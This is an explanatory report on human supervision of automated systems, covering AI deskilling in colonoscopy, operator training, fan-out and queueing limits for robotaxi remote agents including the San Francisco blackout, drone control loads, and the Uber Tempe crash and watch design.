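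The results with the AI switched on are another reason for caution. The doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials in which such systems raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. Perhaps the Polish doctors had declined so much within three months that the AI could not make up for it. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would explain the low rates both with and without the AI. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

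Two prospective studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
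|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Their detection rate afterward looks higher than before, but some of them did few examinations in the last phase. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (1.03 times, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34), so there was no clear sign of lasting learning or a loss of skill. For the experienced group, the odds afterward were 0.93 times the odds before (interval from 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding Polish estimate was 0.70. A fall that large looks unlikely in Norway, although the two teams used different AI systems and measures.

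*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 matched patients at a Japanese center with AI in half its examination rooms, and found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal, which seems about right.

If the fall in the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate is real, forgetting may not be the cause, because they had 27 years of experience on average and three months is a short time to lose a skill they were still using. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Extra practice may do little for such doctors, and regular feedback on their own unaided detection rates might help more.

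### What unaided practice costs

Experts who responded to the Polish study called for regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. But the Polish centers still did 47% of their examinations without AI after introducing it. So either the fall had another cause, or working unaided about half the time was not enough to prevent it.

Unaided practice on real cases also gives up the machine's help in those cases. Its net benefit is

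(outage cases × improvement without the aid) + (aided cases × improvement with the aid) − (practice cases × benefit of the aid)

Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year. It reserves 100 for practice without AI, and the AI breaks down during another 20. If the AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, as in the pooled trials, the clinic makes 8 fewer detections in the practice cases. If practice keeps unaided detection 6 points higher than it would otherwise be, the clinic gains 1.2 detections during the breakdowns, far too few to justify the practice.

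The result changes if practice also makes doctors better at noticing what the AI overlooks. One extra detection per 100 in the remaining 880 examinations would add 8.8, for a total gain of 10 against a loss of 8. The value of scheduled practice on real patients therefore depends mostly on whether it improves doctors' performance with the AI on, which none of these studies measured.

Operators can often keep their skills without harm to the public. Casner and colleagues point to good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain reasoning skills. Robotaxi operators can work through recorded requests for which the company has since established the right answer. Half an hour of this in a 40-hour week takes 1.25% of staff time and puts no passenger at risk. On live requests, an operator can give her own answer before the software shows its suggestion, if the car is safely stopped and a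 few more seconds will do no harm.

### Choosing scenarios from incidents

Refresher courses can cover only a few scenarios. Airlines traditionally tested pilots on a fixed list of maneuvers, such as an engine failure at takeoff, and much of the list dated from the early jets. Designers of evidence-based training instead choose scenarios by studying accidents, incident reports, recordings of routine flights and earlier training results to find out what causes trouble for crews of a given generation of aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, published a manual on the method in 2013.

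An airline that uses the method covers the main threats over a cycle of about three years and repeats the important ones more often. The crew first flies a realistic scenario while an instructor looks for weaknesses. The crew then practices maneuvers that depend on well-drilled skill, and spends the remaining time on scenarios that develop broader abilities. The instructor grades competencies such as communication, workload management and problem-solving, because the next real emergency is unlikely to match any rehearsed one. For example, refresher practice did not help the 747 pilots with unfamiliar instrument faults.

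A robotaxi company could adopt most of this. It has recordings of every request, so it can find the ones that operators answered wrongly or slowly and turn them into exercises. It should also include near misses and answers that were correct only by luck, because accidents alone would provide few exercises.

The three-year cycle doesn't suit robotaxis, because their behavior may change from one month to the next, while an airliner's stays much the same for years. A change introduced on August 20, 2025 made Waymo's cars drive past school buses, and the whole fleet had the correction by November 17. An operator who took refresher courses in July and January would have had no training on that behavior while it lasted.

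Rare failures are also hard to train for. If one occurs once in 50,000 requests and the fleet makes 10,000 requests a month (both illustrative figures), the company will see it about once every five months, and with monthly releases the software may have changed five times in between. The company can partly solve this by separating scenarios that depend on the outside world from those that depend on the software. A power cut, a police officer's hand signals or a crowd leaving a stadium will still be worth practicing after an update. Engineers need to rerun scenarios based on software faults against each new release, and trainers should retire those in which the fault no longer occurs.

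### Retraining after an update

Stensrud and colleagues call for a new analysis of training content for each version of a system. If releases are monthly, the analysis has to be quick. One way to do it quickly is to sort the changes by how much they affect what an operator relies on.

| What the release changes | Example | Before the operator's next shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that she sees or relies on | Faster route calculations | A line in the release notes |
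| The screen | A new button for closing a street | A few minutes' practice |
| The system's behavior | Cars wait longer behind a stopped bus | Old and new behavior side by side, then a short test |
| Modes or authority | Silence now lets a car proceed | Simulator training and a new certification |

Changes in the last row are the most dangerous for experienced operators, who have a strong habit to unlearn. They have to practice until they no longer wait for the car to prompt them, because reading that it now proceeds unless they object isn't enough.

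This system can only handle changes the engineers know about. A trainer who knew only that Waymo's August 2025 release changed its predictions of other road users would have had no reason to prepare operators for school buses. Operators should therefore have an easy way to report unexpected behavior by a car, and someone should compare those reports with the date of the latest release.

All 11 pilots in Scheff's interviews who had used early automation said that its failures and unexpected behavior had affected their trust in it. Many pilots later found that the system had surprised them because they had not fully understood it, and they regained trust with practice. Prompt retraining may prevent some of this unnecessary distrust, and may also keep operators from relying on behavior that has changed.

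### Can training make up for a bad monitoring job?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. The failure of Skitka's "Verify" labels fits this conclusion, as does Bainbridge's doubt that people can stay alert through long, quiet watches.

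Manzey also helped run the Berlin experiments, in which training cut missed faults from 80% to 18% at the first silent failure. The two findings are compatible because simple practice with a reliable machine mostly teaches people that it is reliable, whereas the Berlin trainees experienced failures. The reduction was also only partial, since most trainees still accepted the false diagnosis.

Training seems to work best for teaching knowledge, such as which failures occur, what they look like and which readings would reveal them. There is much less evidence that it can help people stay alert for longer. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring, but they question whether people can get much better at it when a system seldom fails. Training also cannot make up for too little time to respond, as when a hazard arrives in three seconds and a practiced operator needs eight.

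An organization can find out whether training is likely to fix its problem by giving its best-trained operators a realistic simulator shift with a failure late in a quiet stretch. If they see the fault but misread it, better training may help. If they don't notice it at all, another course is unlikely to change that, and the money would be better spent on an alarm, a shorter watch or a different division of the work.

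## How many systems can one person supervise?

Even a well-trained operator can work through only one hard problem at a time, so the number of systems she can supervise depends on how often each one needs help and how long she takes to provide it.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich derived a formula for fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They imagined a simple robot that travels in whatever direction a person gives it until it meets a tree or a rock, and then waits. The longer nobody attends to the robot, the less progress it makes on average. Neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below a chosen acceptable minimum, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again.

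Each robot repeats a cycle of neglect followed by interaction, and it occupies the operator only during the interaction:

share of the operator's time per robot = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If one robot takes a tenth of her time, she can handle ten of them. Fan-out is therefore one divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

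Suppose a drone can fly for 9 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 1 minute. One operator's fan-out is then 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 drones. The added 1 is the drone the operator is helping while the other nine fly unattended.

According to the formula, fan-out rises when robots need help less often or when helping them takes less time. Olsen and Goodrich warned that improving one can worsen the other. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions may run longer on its own, but writing them may take so long that the operator gains nothing. A slower robot also has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. And an operator who distrusts a robot will step in before it needs help. Fan-out therefore depends on the particular machine, task, screen and operator, so a company can't carry the number over from one operation to another.

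Researchers can measure fan-out directly by adding robots until overall performance stops improving. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a search task in which Olsen and Wood found this plateau at about eight simulated robots, but the paper also found tasks with no plateau. A plateau can also come from the task rather than the operator, since ten robots looking for two targets will mostly duplicate one another's work.

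A more recent estimate comes from *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising fleets of inspection drones. In pilot tests, each drone needed its operator's attention about once every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were takeoffs after charging, which took about 5 seconds. The rest were either manual control, which took about 38 seconds, or route changes, which took about 51. The average interaction therefore took between 22 and 28 seconds, which gives a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones.

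These numbers apply when the operator deals with each machine separately. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one person commanded 8 to 12 robots, and notes that an operator who sends a single command to a whole group spends far less time on each robot. This works only when all the robots need the same instruction.

### What waiting does to the number

The formula describes an ideal operator who notices every problem at once and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because she has not realized that it needs her, which can take seconds or minutes. Both delays go into the denominator:

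fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the illustrative case, modest delays more than halve the number of drones.

| What the calculation includes | Minutes | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 9 ÷ 1 + 1 | 10 |
| Also 30 seconds in a queue | 9 ÷ 1.5 + 1 | 7 |
| Also 90 seconds before she notices | 9 ÷ 3 + 1 | 4 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured their waiting times in a simulation in which each operator supervised four identical drones on a mission to attack air defenses. The drones began with planned routes and targets. The operator watched them, replanned when threats appeared or moved, and in some versions armed and fired the weapons by hand. Including the waiting times reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the drones waited mostly because operators failed to notice that they needed help. In a highly automated version, operators dealt only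 with exceptions but still had to notice when a drone needed help, and the reduction was 36%.

The 67% is a change in a calculated limit. Nobody in the simulation had more than four drones, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when an operator has ten. The formula is also circular, because a vehicle's time in the queue depends on how many vehicles there are. A company that measures waiting times with four drones and uses them to justify ten will underestimate the waiting. Cummings and Mitchell offered their version as a more cautious upper limit, not a forecast. A company would need to test its operators with the number of vehicles it plans to give them.

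In the experiment reported in *Introducing ROADS* (2025), 23 people acted as remote operators for automated vehicles that had stopped at roadworks. They used three control methods at four levels of demand. The average wait per request rose as requests became more frequent. At every level, path planning produced the shortest waits and trajectory guidance the longest. This suggests that a better control method can let the same operator support more vehicles.

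### How busy can an operator be?

Utilization is the share of time an operator spends actively working on a task. An operator at the full fan-out of ten drones has a utilization of 100%, which leaves no time to write a log entry, drink water or think about what might go wrong next.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. With that limit, the illustrative operator can supervise seven drones instead of ten. The 70% limit is a rule of thumb, and an operator who slightly exceeds it will not suddenly fail. Utilization also counts all busy minutes equally, although a routine takeoff is much easier to handle than a drone that has lost its GPS signal. Very low utilization can be a problem too, because operators also have difficulties when they have too little to do.

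An average can also hide how the work bunches together. An operator who is busy 30% of the time can still get three alerts in the same minute. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) recorded how often a person had to rescue a robot arm while it practiced four tasks, and estimated that one person with ten such robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper notes that these averages put no limit on how many robots may need help at once or how long they may wait.

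### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

A company with many operators can reduce this bunching by pooling them, so that each request goes to whoever is free. Waymo pools its remote assistance agents. According to its letter to Senator Markey, a car's request goes to an available agent certified for that type of request, who answers it and returns to the pool. Waymo uses the city, the time of day and the expected number of trips to forecast how many agents it will need.

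If each agent instead has her own cars, her other cars have to wait while she is busy with one, even when dozens of her colleagues are idle. The table shows illustrative average waits for requests that take 30 seconds on average to handle. The waits come from standard queueing formulas, which apply when requests arrive independently from a large fleet and handling times vary randomly.

| Share of time agents are busy | One agent with her own cars | Pool of 70 agents |
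|---|---|---|
| 36% | 17 seconds | Practically none |
| 70% | 70 seconds | Practically none |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | About 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | About 5 seconds |

Pooling is much more efficient, but it gives less warning of overload. A lone agent's cars wait longer as she gets busier, so her manager can see the problem developing. In the pool, waits are still only about five seconds when the agents are busy 95% of the time. If demand then rises by 10%, requests arrive faster than the agents can answer them and the queue keeps growing.

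Waymo's February 2026 figures, about 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, show how this can happen. The company does not disclose its request rate, so the rates and times here are illustrative. If each request takes 30 seconds, one agent can answer 120 an hour and 70 agents can answer 8,400.

Suppose first that each car sends one request an hour. The 3,000 requests take 25 hours of work, which keeps 25 agents busy on average and leaves 45 free (the 36% row of the table).

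Now suppose each car sends six requests per hour of driving. The fleet generates 18,000 requests an hour but only 8,400 can be answered, so a backlog forms at once. It grows by 160 requests a minute at first, and after ten minutes about a thousand cars are standing still. The growth then slows because waiting cars don't send new requests. The queue levels off at about 1,530 cars, each waiting about 11 minutes for a 30-second answer.

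The fan-out formula gives the same result. A car that drives for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention has a fan-out of 600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 21. Seventy agents can therefore keep 1,470 cars going, and the other 1,530 have to wait in the street. Waymo would need about 214 agents, three times as many as it had, to answer 18,000 requests an hour and keep utilization below 70%.

The example leaves out requests that Waymo's cars resolve themselves. In its letter to Markey, the company wrote that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Those requests drop out of the queue, which reduces the load on agents when they are busy. This works only if the cars are allowed to proceed without an answer.

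### Ratios at Waymo and elsewhere

Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* takes the ratio of agents to vehicles as evidence that the software handles nearly all driving without human input. Other published figures support this for ordinary days. Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week in February. Seventy agents on duty at all times work 11,760 hours a week, or at most an average of about 1 minute 46 seconds per ride. The true figure must be lower, since agents also take breaks, check whether cabins are clean and deal with collisions.

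However, the ratio of 43 vehicles per agent is not a fan-out, because nobody outside the company knows what standard of performance the company maintains at that ratio. The 3,000 vehicles are not all on the road at once, so there are fewer than 43 moving cars per agent. The 70 agents also include specialists who deal with emergencies and the police, and agents are allowed to answer only the types of request they are certified for. The pool for any one type of request may therefore be smaller than 70.

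By October 2026 the fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles, and Waymo planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because software improvements have reduced requests per mile. That is plausible for everyday requests, but a fleet five times as large can also produce a much bigger surge of requests.

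Tesla and Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, don't give a ratio in their letters to Markey. Tesla's operators take requests from a queue, and its software assigns each operator to a vehicle. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are in real time. If they have too much to do, it can bring in more staff, move requests to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis available to customers. Reducing the number of robotaxis is useful because it lowers demand, whereas most staffing plans are designed only to keep up with it.

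According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly for safety and partly because taxi drivers might lose their jobs. They have since relaxed the rule. An operator can watch three cars at once, but a Waymo agent can't watch 43, so the two ratios describe different kinds of work. Because the Chinese rule was meant partly to protect jobs, it is also poor evidence of how many cars a person can safely supervise.

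Ocean Infinity uses a small team on shore to oversee several uncrewed vessels on coastal surveillance. Haagensen (2026), an executive at the company, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* that this depends on data, procedures and decision-making designed for the purpose. He also stresses planning recovery in advance, because nobody is on board to fix a fault. He does not say how many vessels each person oversees.

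### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including about 130,000 homes and businesses. Traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

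The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so the software handled most of them. The trouble came from many cars requesting confirmation at once. The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission and the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

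| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers begin phoning its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level, and agents take longer to answer |
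| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way; it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car blocks one of the fire crews |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day |

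Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported at least 63 retrievals. It also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused stops with vehicles.

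City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on one call. The emergency line was getting about 40% more calls than usual that day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

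Waymo and the city disagree about how much harm the cars did. Waymo points out that its 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary congestion or by other drivers. It knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city documented at least four. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that day, compared with 6 the Saturday before, and believes its staff were too busy to record many others. The city concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Waymo has not published how long each stop lasted, so its total doesn't distinguish brief pauses at the curb from long stops that would block an ambulance.

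Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and that the cause was an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. The timeline partly supports him. Firefighters had to move a car more than three and a half hours before the suspension, and Waymo decided to stop service nearly an hour after the surge in requests. But one blocked car at 2:20 p.m. did not prove that hundreds would stop that evening, and Waymo reports that its cars did well in the first few hours. The division between software and management is also less clear than Koopman suggests, because the software required the cars to wait for an agent.

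In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others and suspected that the queue of requests might have made matters worse. Agents who answer requests in order of arrival may free a car that has nowhere to go while the car in front of it is still waiting. They need to free the front car first, but a system that treats each car separately may not show them which one that is. Smith presented this as speculation, and Waymo has not confirmed it. But the company told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had since created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

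### When the whole fleet asks at once

The table of waits for pooled agents depends on the requests being independent. For example, one car meeting a double-parked van doesn't make another car more likely to meet an odd row of cones. In the example fleet with one request per car per hour, 25 requests are in progress on average, and random variation would typically move that number up or down by about 5. A jump to 70 would be so unlikely that planners could ignore it.

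A blackout makes the same thing happen to hundreds of cars at once. Suppose, again for illustration, that 829 of the 3,000 cars are in the blacked-out part of the city and the rest each send one request an hour as usual. Those requests use 2,171 of the 8,400 answers the agents can give in an hour, which leaves about 6,200. The 829 cars will use up the remainder if each sends a request every eight minutes, and a car crossing a blacked-out district might meet a dark traffic signal at every block. Just over a quarter of the fleet can therefore overwhelm the agents who serve all of it, including cars in cities that still have power.

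A company can't tell from its average ratio alone whether it has enough agents for a surge in requests. Seventy agents were ample in the ordinary case and far too few in the blackout, although the ratio was the same in both. A more useful calculation starts from the worst plausible event in each city, such as an earthquake, a storm, a failed software release or the end of a football match. The company can then estimate how many vehicles the event would affect, how many requests each vehicle would send and how long each answer would take.

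Such an event may also remove the usual protections against overload. On a normal day, Waymo's cars resolve most of their own requests before an agent answers. At some unlit traffic signals, they were designed to wait for the agent, so requests they might otherwise have resolved themselves stayed in the queue. Stopped cars added to the congestion, which can delay other robotaxis and retrieval crews. Calls from the public and the emergency services rose at the same time.

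Hiring enough agents for the worst hour would be expensive, and most of them would sit idle for the rest of the year. Waymo has instead mainly tried to reduce the number of requests and react sooner. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they need less help. The company told the supervisors that it had also given its hotline staff more training, but it declined to say when it would increase capacity. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a new state rule requiring companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

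Marking an area works like a single command to a swarm, because one action can replace hundreds of separate answers. One mistake can therefore affect hundreds of cars. When a remote agent gave a car in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus, only that car received it. But someone who marks the wrong district, or forgets to remove the mark when the power returns, could mislead every car in the marked area. A second person should check actions like this, and the company can spare someone to do so because they happen so rarely.

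Suspending the service takes time, because passengers are still on board and the cars have to find somewhere to park or drive back through the same dark junctions. In San Francisco, most of the reports came in after Waymo had stopped offering rides. A company therefore needs to decide in advance what level of demand will trigger a suspension, and set it well below the level at which the queue gets out of control. The trigger should be the rate of requests or the agents' utilization rather than the waiting time, because waits in a large pool hardly change until the agents are almost fully occupied.

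### Flying one aircraft and directing others

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct combat drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, while flying their own aircraft. Remote agents, by contrast, have no other job while they answer a request. The Air Force has ordered two drone designs into production and plans to have at least 500 drones by 2032. It wants F-22 pilots to be the first to control them from the air. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that people have proposed ratios from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, but that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

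Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned about this at a conference on December 1, 2026. He said military operators in general face a "massive cognitive load" that overwhelms their ability to do everything asked of them in real time. He said of the drones that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the Air Force has connected everything. He proposed making the pilot's decisions simple and intuitive, however complex the technology behind them, and finding the mistakes in simulation before risking lives. His warning is informed testimony about the problem, but he gave no measurements to show how many drones are too many.

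The fan-out formula shows how much a pilot's other work limits the number of drones she can direct. Suppose each drone needs 15 seconds of attention every two minutes, or 12.5% of a person's time. Someone with nothing else to do could direct eight. If flying and fighting take up 60% of a pilot's time, the remaining 40% is enough for three. If she should also stay below 70% utilization, only 10% remains, which is less than one drone needs.

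This calculation is crude because attention does not divide neatly. A pilot whose eyes and hands are fully occupied may still be able to give a spoken order, and a drone that needs one order for a whole attack takes much less of her time than one that needs an order for every turn. A good interface could therefore considerably raise the number of drones she can supervise. But the average again obscures the worst moments, because demand from the drones is likely to peak when she has the least time for them. An enemy missile, for example, may force her to maneuver at the same time as her drones need new orders.

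A pilot also has no pool of colleagues to take the next request. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to pass control of drones to one another, so a pilot in trouble could hand her drones to someone less busy. The recipient would still need time to work out where the drones are and what they are doing, and may be just as busy if she is flying in the same battle.

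## How should the job be designed so that operators can and do intervene?

An operator supervising only one vehicle can still fail to intervene. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator was in the driver's seat, with a working steering wheel and brake pedal. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the operator and the software were doing and how Uber had arranged the operator's work.

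### The crash in Tempe

The car was on its second lap of a test route, traveling at about 45 mph on a dry, lit road. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

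The software then suppressed any emergency response for one second, a delay the engineers had added to limit false alarms and give the operator time to take over. They had also designed the software not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. Video from a camera facing her shows that she looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She last looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer too late. NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

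Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. GM's Cruise still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Green writes in *Death By Uber 3* that some Uber employees had warned against the change.

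Uber banned phone use and had cameras that could have revealed it, but supervisors rarely watched the video unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber fired nine and retrained the others. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. In late 2017, Uber had given her a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

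Uber's self-driving car unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB concluded that this inadequate safety culture had helped create the conditions for the operator's long distraction. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the failures of the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

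### Which failures were the operator's?

A careful operator in the same job that night would probably have prevented Herzberg's death. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, inexperience and poor knowledge of the system. The operator's show was already playing about three minutes before she reached a public road, so her distraction was more deliberate than attention drifting during a quiet watch. But she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and those uneventful trips may have persuaded her that looking away was safe.

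The same operator in a better-designed job would probably not have killed Herzberg. A second person in the car would have seen the phone. An alarm that responded to the operator's gaze would have sounded many times before the crash. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

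The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failures as contributing factors. Marc Green, a human-factors consultant who runs the website Visual Expert, finds this ranking surprising because the NTSB also accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation. If the aim is to prevent another crash, he seems right to question the ranking, because Uber had already caught 18 other operators with phones and replacing this one would not have solved the problem.

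When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept the Volvo's automatic braking on. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Because it made all these changes together, we can't tell from its later record how much each one helped.

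### How long should a watch last?

The length of a shift mostly affects fatigue, while the length of a watch (unbroken time at the task) affects attention. Before the crash, Uber required operators to take a break only after 4.5 hours of driving. It later cut this to two hours and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. These limits are sensible but would not have prevented the crash, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes.

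Watches are much shorter in airport security. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on aviation security research, describes a study in which screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The first drop was only 2%, but the decline then accelerated.

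A screener with a line of bags is much busier than an operator on a quiet night, but Mackworth's observers had very little to do and also got worse after half an hour. Breaks every 20 to 30 minutes therefore seem a reasonable starting point for people who watch continuously. The case for breaks is weaker for remote agents who only answer requests, since each request gives them something new to attend to.

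Operators can do other work between watches instead of resting. For example, an operator could watch for 20 minutes and then spend 40 minutes reviewing recorded incidents or calling passengers. The company would need three people for each desk, but it would get useful work from all of them.

Very short watches also have a drawback, because the next operator needs time to understand the situation. If that takes two minutes (an illustrative figure), the changeover takes up 10% of a 20-minute watch and about 3% of a 60-minute watch.

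### Enough work, and the right kind

Designers can also keep the operator busier during the watch. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping a person's workload within a suitable range, because having too little to do can be as disastrous as having too much.

Any extra task should make operators look at and think about the system they are supervising, since unrelated work can distract them from it. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people missed many failures only when they had other tasks to do. Uber's operator had to take her eyes off the road to record an event on a tablet. A remote operator might instead predict a car's next move, or choose between two routes before the software shows its choice.

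Another option is to leave part of the real task to the operator. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people worked in an air traffic control simulation with automation that sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Those with the lower degree of automation resolved the missed conflicts faster.

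A second person can share the monitoring. In *Always in (partner) action?*, a flight simulation study, pairs did better than individuals on tasks that needed quick reactions, such as monitoring the aircraft's systems. A partner helped with the continuous task of tracking a target by hand only when pairs were given certain instructions. But Skitka found that a second crew member did not reduce automation bias. A partner may be more useful for noticing events than for questioning advice that both people have seen.

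### Handing the task back

Adaptive automation moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. It can take work away from an overloaded operator or give work back to one who has become too passive.

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested how temporarily returning an automated task to people affects their monitoring. Participants flew a simulated aircraft for three half-hour sessions, handling the tracking and fuel management tasks by hand while automation handled the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. The control groups never did.

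Everyone detected automation failures poorly during the first 40 minutes. Two groups then had ten minutes of manual control, and both caught significantly more failures once the automation was running again.

*Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007) tested shorter but repeated manual periods with 54 students. The students detected more malfunctions during each five-minute period of manual control, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, or the experiment, with only nine people per condition, may have been too small to reveal a lasting benefit.

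Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured where people looked during a 90-minute test. When the automation was perfectly reliable, participants spent less and less time looking at the automated task. Planned periods of manual control made this decline much smaller. This result is encouraging, but people can look at a display without noticing a failure.

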